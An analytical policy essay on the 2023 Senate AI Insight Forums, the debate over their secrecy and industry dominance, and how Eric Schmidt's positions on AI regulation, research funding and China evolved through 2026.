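Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's own leadership team, objected mainly to the secrecy. If tech billionaires wanted rules that protected "their near-monopolies," she told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023), they could lobby for them in public. The Senate already had hearings for that, she said, and witnesses at hearings sometimes testify under oath. The day before, she had called for an investigation of Musk's satellite company over claims that it may have limited the Ukrainian military's access to its network. She attended the forum wanting to ask him about this but had no chance to.

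Schumer said that closing the doors made the discussion more open, according to NBC Bay Area. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, agreed. He told Lazzaro that nobody was trying to get a partisan moment on television and that the senators who came wanted to learn. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Her account is good evidence that the day was useful, but it doesn't show that secrecy made it useful. Cantwell also found the meeting helpful but could not see why it had to be private.

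The Senate also got advice outside the forum. By the end of that week, it would have held about a dozen public hearings on AI. On September 12, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee met to discuss legislation, and Senator John Hickenlooper chaired a hearing on AI transparency, summarized by CSET (2023), a Georgetown University research center. Leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI had already testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee, and Schmidt had testified to two House committees.

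The public could therefore still learn what these people thought in general, but not what they told senators that day. Nobody outside the room can compare Schmidt's advice with his public arguments or hold him to it. Schumer said future forums might be open. They stayed closed, but his office posted written statements from most participants in the later forums, which solved part of the problem.

### Companies advising on their own rules

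Hawley's objection would have applied even to a televised forum. He called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*) and thought it absurd to ask such companies how to regulate them. He said they had also offered to shape the rules for social media in whatever way benefited them most. He refused to enter the room, according to The Washington Times (2023).

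Several senators who distrusted the big technology companies disagreed with him. Ted Cruz said the Senate should hear from everybody and that elected members could make up their own minds. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas. The most awkward reply came from Blumenthal, Hawley's partner on the licensing plan, which was the strictest major proposal before the Senate. He had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before that week's hearing, and said testimony from witnesses like Smith had helped inform their framework.

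Rounds argued that the guests competed with one another and held different views. Microsoft and IBM did disagree about licensing, and senators could hear both sides. Confino noticed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Confino's example was Zuckerberg, who praised open-source AI after Meta had released its Llama 2 model free to the public in July.

But competition protects senators only where the companies' interests differ. Nearly all of them would benefit from more federal spending on AI, and Schumer said it was clear after the discussion that government needed to help pay for innovation. Schmidt's $32 billion proposal may have been a good one, but it was the kind that a group like this was least likely to challenge.

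Six days after the forum, Fortune published Lazzaro's (2023) *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, a broader attack on the industry's reasoning. Lazzaro contrasted the raised hands at the forum with the many warnings that regulation would stifle American AI and help China. She cited the investor Bill Gurley, who got a standing ovation at a conference for saying that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington. She pointed out that people who invest in AI have a financial interest in keeping it unregulated. She did not name Schmidt, though he used the China argument and had AI investments.

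The article is weak evidence that the executives were insincere, because Gurley and the other industry figures whom Lazzaro quoted against regulation had not been at the forum and so were not among those who raised their hands. She is more convincing when she argues that the industry treats innovation as the main thing at stake and losing it as the worst possible outcome. AI was already affecting home loans, policing and copyright, and a senator who asks only whether a rule would slow the United States in its race with China will not learn whether the rule would prevent harm in those areas.

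### The missing experts

Other critics objected more to the shortage of people who study AI without selling it than to the executives' presence. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had studied bias in algorithms, was the only academic at the forum. Two weeks earlier she had posted that many of the CEOs would be "talking heads" for their policy teams and that academia and civil society were badly underrepresented. She suspected that officials wrongly assumed these groups knew less about the technology. Another guest, Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, conceded that the list might not be the most representative.

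Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, was harsher. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) quotes a post in which she wrote that this was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities." The advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more human rights organizations that represent Black, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer to ask for a voice. The guest list included the Writers Guild and the film studios' association, but no artist who used generative AI.

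This criticism bears on Schmidt's claim that outsiders cannot understand what AI can do. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it "a myth" that only the builders of a technology know enough to help regulate it. The two claims are partly compatible, because engineers at OpenAI probably knew best what their next model would be able to do but had no special knowledge of what happens to people when a bank or a police department uses an algorithm. Raji had studied those effects, and at the forum she talked about harms that were already happening.

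Schumer answered that he had brought together "a balanced and diverse group," with ethicists, unions and civil rights leaders alongside the companies. Young challenged Hawley and Warren to say who was missing. Raji was milder after the event. She told the Associated Press that the organizers had taken a lot of care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be," and that it remained to be seen which voices senators would listen to. Her judgment deserves weight because she had complained about the list and then saw how the discussion went.

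The later forums did more to address the complaint. More than 150 experts took part in the nine forums, including many more academics than had attended the first. Venkatasubramanian, who had warned that the first forum would set the tone, attended the second. By Miller's count, the fourth forum, on high-impact uses of AI, had seven people from industry, three academics, two from civil society and two consultants. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended it, said she was glad of the wider range of voices but unhappy that the first forum, perhaps the most visible, had not been balanced.

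She had a point about visibility, since far fewer senators heard the later experts in person. About two-thirds of the Senate came to hear Musk, Zuckerberg and Schmidt. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts at the eighth forum, where the guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI. Staff members also attended, and Capps saw around 80 of them taking notes at the seventh forum.

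## What Schmidt and Washington did next, from late 2023 to December 2026

Within weeks of the first forum, Schmidt was asking governments to do more about AI than he had wanted in the spring. By 2025 he was more worried about China and was asking Congress for "light touch" regulation. The Senate's AI Working Group adopted his old commission's spending target but left most decisions about rules to the committees.

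### A climate panel or a nuclear inspectorate

In October 2023 Schmidt spoke at Harvard with the political scientist Graham Allison. Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* reports that Schmidt thought governments would need to lead on regulation, though they would struggle to foresee every misuse. He saw "extreme risks" to human life if guardrails did not constrain OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic and if the companies' financial incentives conflicted with human values. Five months earlier he had wanted the leading companies to set the limits themselves.

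He went further at an Axios event on November 28. According to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, he called for global regulation through organizations like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IPCC assesses research for governments and has no regulatory power, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. When the interviewer asked whether global regulation was feasible, Schmidt chose the weaker model, saying the best path was an IPCC-like body to give policymakers accurate information. He reasoned that the world had needed about 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on a test ban treaty and would not have that long with AI.

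He also said that senior engineers in the industry wanted regulation, and he said of the guardrails companies were putting on their models that "none of us believe that this is strong enough." But he expected things to be "fine for some years," until computers could set their own objectives, which he thought was five to ten years away. An advisory panel makes sense as a first step on that timetable, though it would still have left the companies in charge of safeguards he considered inadequate.

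### The December statement

Schmidt returned to the Senate on December 6 for the ninth forum, on national security. In his written statement, he said that developers tested a model after training it and then added guardrails, which a sophisticated attacker could apparently remove without much trouble. He wrote that smaller models, many of them open source, trailed the best ones by 18 months to two years, so a discovery at one company would spread around the world within a few years. He expected powerful models that people could misuse to appear at least on the dark web.

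He proposed agreeing on thresholds. If a model could do some particular thing, "then we should stop and consider how to handle this new capability." He did not explain who would set the thresholds, who would stop or whether the law would require them to.

The answers matter because his own account of the problem points toward strict rules. Nobody can recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it, so any check has to come before release. The check also has to cover companies behind the leaders, which will reach the same capability about two years later and which a voluntary agreement among the leading laboratories would miss. A law that required tests before release, with power to refuse release, would work better, but it would come close to licensing, and Schmidt did not ask for it. He deserves some credit for raising the problem, because he had invested in companies that made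 these smaller models.

The statement is closer to light-touch regulation in its treatment of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a person. He wanted to apply "the same laws we have for humans" to them and to hold their owners accountable. This is sensible for ordinary wrongs such as fraud, where the victim can sue the agent's owner. But courts mostly act after the harm, and no owner could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

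Miller describes that day's discussion, based on accounts from people who were there. Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then questioned Schmidt first. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government funding. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical workers, objected that this meant "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars" and needed strict oversight. He was the only union leader among the 21 guests, two of whom came from civil liberties groups.

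### The $32 billion

Of the ideas that passed from Schmidt's circle into a Senate document, the funding proposal is the easiest to trace. The NSCAI had proposed raising federal spending on AI research outside defense in steps to $8 billion, $16 billion and then $32 billion a year. A speaker at the first forum, almost certainly Schmidt, asked for $32 billion. At the second forum, on innovation, Miller found that the industry guests concentrated on research funding, and Ylli Bajraktari, who runs SCSP, was among the participants. In December Schmidt repeated the figure and said it would match Cold War spending as a share of the economy. That comparison suggests the country could afford the sum but doesn't show that AI research needed it.

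The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group adopted the target in its May 2024 roadmap and credited the NSCAI. It urged the Senate Appropriations Committee and the executive branch to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible, and suggested emergency funding to close the gap. Some of the money would have gone to oversight, including testing facilities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the new US AI Safety Institute and better software for the office that enforces export controls. But the roadmap was only advice, and the four senators could not appropriate money without the rest of Congress.

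On regulation the roadmap is much less definite:

- It encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards.
- It asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, which they could update as research advanced.
- It asked them to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, and when, if ever, to put export controls on powerful AI systems.
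- It held that existing consumer protection and civil rights law must apply to AI, and told committees to look for gaps.

A company could have ignored the first item without penalty, and the others left the hard choices to somebody else. The senators gave a number for spending but none for safety, such as a level of capability at which testing becomes compulsory. This was a weakness after nine forums, and civil liberties groups had warned about it. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, who attended the ninth forum, told Miller that enforceable safeguards on national security uses of AI had "barely taken shape." In the roadmap's national security chapter, the senators ask committees whether to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, but they propose no new limits on surveillance.

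The senators said in their defense that they had never meant to replace the committees. They described the roadmap as a list of areas where they had found agreement, not a complete set of proposals, and Rounds had said in December that it was time for the committees to step in. That fit the plan Schumer had announced, but the plan did not quickly produce a law. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the United States still had no federal AI regulation.

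Schmidt's unusual access gave him a chance to influence these outcomes. Either he or Bajraktari took part in the first, second and ninth forums. The roadmap also tells committees to consider the biological weapons advice of the NSCAI and the biotechnology commission on which he served. The $32 billion figure clearly came from a body he had led.

But 14 other commissioners shared responsibility for the NSCAI's report, and the senators could have read it without ever meeting Schmidt. Schumer may have wanted a large spending bill anyway. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology and attended the second forum, told Miller that Schumer seemed to think of the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking. The evidence that Schmidt influenced the rules is even weaker. His thresholds resemble the roadmap's capability-based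 approach, but forum participants had proposed several ways to sort AI systems by risk, and the roadmap doesn't link this one to him. Congress's failure to regulate AI isn't evidence of his influence either, because Congress often fails to pass laws even when nobody has argued against them.

### How far behind China was

Schmidt's estimates of China's position have varied a lot. In October 2023, the Harvard Gazette quoted him as saying that China was "a couple years behind," short of advanced chips and Chinese-language training data, but that "they're going to win." In November 2024, he told another Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson. In written testimony to the House in April 2025, he again put the United States ahead, but called its lead "fragile" and wrote that China was "out-organizing us as a nation."

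China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), published by a Chinese state newspaper, reports that he told a business conference in San Francisco on October 22, 2026, that the gap was about six months, and that it had been one or two years a year or two earlier. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in November 2024, because if China was at least a year behind around then, the United States was not losing. He may have been talking about different things, perhaps overall momentum in one case and the quality of the best models in the other, but his listeners could not have known that.

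His explanations for China's progress are more useful than his dates. At Harvard in 2024 he pointed to plentiful electricity, government subsidies and talented engineers. He admitted that he and other experts had expected export controls on chips to hold China back, and said this "worked for a while." ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese technology report, has him saying that Chinese developers had built top models on weaker hardware, with the help of Huawei's chips and clever software. (ITHome dates these remarks to May 2026 but places them at SCSP's second annual expo, which took place in June 2025, so they may be a year older than they look.)

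American rules about AI models are not among these causes. By Schmidt's own numbers, China closed most of a two-year gap while Washington regulated AI very lightly. This suggests that electricity and chips mattered more than freedom from regulation.

### Racing to superintelligence

His reason for worrying about China also changed. In 2023 he had mostly described AI as a technology that would strengthen economies and armies over time, and on that view a delay of a few months matters little. By November 2024 he was talking about a finish line. He said at Harvard that the first country to build AI with human-level abilities would get AI scientists that worked far faster than people, and that "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified." If he is right, a slow approval process could leave the United States far behind, but releasing an untested system would also be much more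 dangerous.

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They warned that treating the AI race like the wartime project to build the atomic bomb could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

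He explained the reasoning at SCSP's expo that June, which Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described. Suppose a rival is about six months behind. Normally that would be a fairly stable balance. But if AI progress becomes steep enough, the rival may realize that it will never catch up, and it would then have to consider bombing the leader's data centers. The proposed answer is a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each side's ability to disrupt the other's projects would slow both down. (Goldman traces the doctrine to a book Schmidt co-wrote in 2021, but it is the central idea of the March 2025 paper.)

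A month after the paper appeared, Schmidt told the House that it was "crucial that America get there first." Perhaps he objected only to a government crash program and was happy for private companies to race. But a rival that feared permanent defeat would hardly care who owned the data center. His October 2026 estimate put China in almost exactly the same position as the imaginary rival he had described.

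### What he meant by "light touch"

At a hearing on AI and energy on April 9, 2025, Schmidt told members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the industry needed skilled immigrants, "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats" and, most of all, electricity. The transcript is in *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025).

Representative Bob Latta asked Schmidt what he meant by a "light touch." Schmidt began with China, saying that the government should have some kind of safety institute that worked with classified information to find out what its opponents were doing. He said that American companies were already trying hard to keep their models safe, and that he belonged to a group that discussed the subject informally every week. He thought it was probably good to have an agreement under which the government "is aware of what the companies are doing," and said this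 was what he meant by a light touch.

The agreement would be very light regulation, since a government that knows about a dangerous model but has no power over it can only ask the company to wait. Still, the agreement would give officials information they might otherwise lack, and it's hard to write good rules without that.

David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary and fellow witness, made the best argument against Schmidt. Turk agreed that the United States had to win the race, but he wanted testing by government experts before a model's release to be "a requirement." He argued that AI companies do not employ nuclear weapons designers, so they may not recognize when a model's output could help a terrorist build a bomb.

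Schmidt argued in 2023 that nobody in government knew enough to regulate AI. But the government knows things that companies don't about the threats he later wanted to regulate, and much of that knowledge is secret. Neither side can do the tests well alone, which is a strong argument for industry-informed regulation. It is also an argument for making the tests compulsory, because a voluntary program would miss any company that chose not to take part.

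Schmidt had already moved somewhat from his 2023 remarks. According to Fortune, he told an interviewer in December 2024 that "government has a role" and recalled that Henry Kissinger, his late co-author, believed technologists should not make these decisions alone. In his written testimony for the April hearing, he was also less permissive than in his answer to Latta, calling for "robust governance structures" for AI with human-level abilities and possible regulation "focused on liability in extreme cases." He told the committee that Congress would probably end up regulating American AI companies quite heavily because their work was so important, though he was "not calling for it."

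His practical objection was that American law would have little effect on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download for free. He thought the best response was "more offense, not more defense," meaning more investment. He was right that a license issued in Washington can't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from publishing a model. But the most capable models in 2025 were still mostly American, and testing those would at least have delayed the free release of the most dangerous abilities.

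Schmidt still used Europe as his example of what to avoid, telling the committee that Europe's main mistake was "overregulation." ITPro's *‘Europe could do it, but it's chosen not to do it’* reported that he had also blamed the structure of European markets in a BBC interview earlier that year. His most specific criticisms of American rules at the hearing were about energy. He said that power lines took an average of 18 years to put in place and that even a "fast" approval for a small nuclear reactor took 12. He expected data centers to need another 29 gigawatts by 2027, about as much as 29 typical nuclear plants produce. A member of Congress could have agreed with all of this and still voted for Turk's tests.

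Schmidt also wanted the government to take an active role in technology. He defended the CHIPS Act's subsidies, praised Congress for restricting chip sales to China, and asked for a White House technology council, ideally led by the vice president. At the SCSP expo two months later, he said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to American companies that build drones.

### Federal policy in 2026

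In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order on voluntary government access to AI models before their release. This is close to the agreement Schmidt had described to Latta, in which companies cooperate by choice and officials learn what they are doing. In the same month, however, the administration used export controls, which are compulsory, against Anthropic. A company that shares its models voluntarily therefore has to bear in mind that the government can also use legal force, and a policy that looks light on paper can still burden a particular company heavily. Schmidt's definition of a light touch did not address this, because he had discussed export controls as a way to slow China, not to govern American developers.

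Schmidt's older claim that American rules would help China looks weaker than it did in 2023, for two reasons. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, points out that China has extensive rules of its own. Schmidt also now expects most countries to use Chinese models, and China Daily reports that he attributed this to their low cost and to how quickly China puts AI to use. A testing requirement for the few most advanced American models would do little to change either of these commercial strengths.

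He has also softened his language about China. At the San Francisco conference he said the competition was not zero-sum and China was not an enemy, and he called for dialogue. The state newspaper that reported these remarks had good reason to select them, but he had made a similar appeal to Congress in 2025, writing that the two countries needed channels to deal with shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and accidental escalation.

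Washington has accepted part of that advice. The US and China now have a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, and Brookings held an event on them in November 2026, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. But Washington has rejected the global regulation that Schmidt wanted in 2023, as Euronews reported four days before that event in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position may be partly self-interested, since a country that is six months behind gains if the leading country slows down. An emergency channel lets officials talk after an incident, but it cannot assess the evidence for policymakers as the IPCC does or inspect a data center as the IAEA inspects a reactor.
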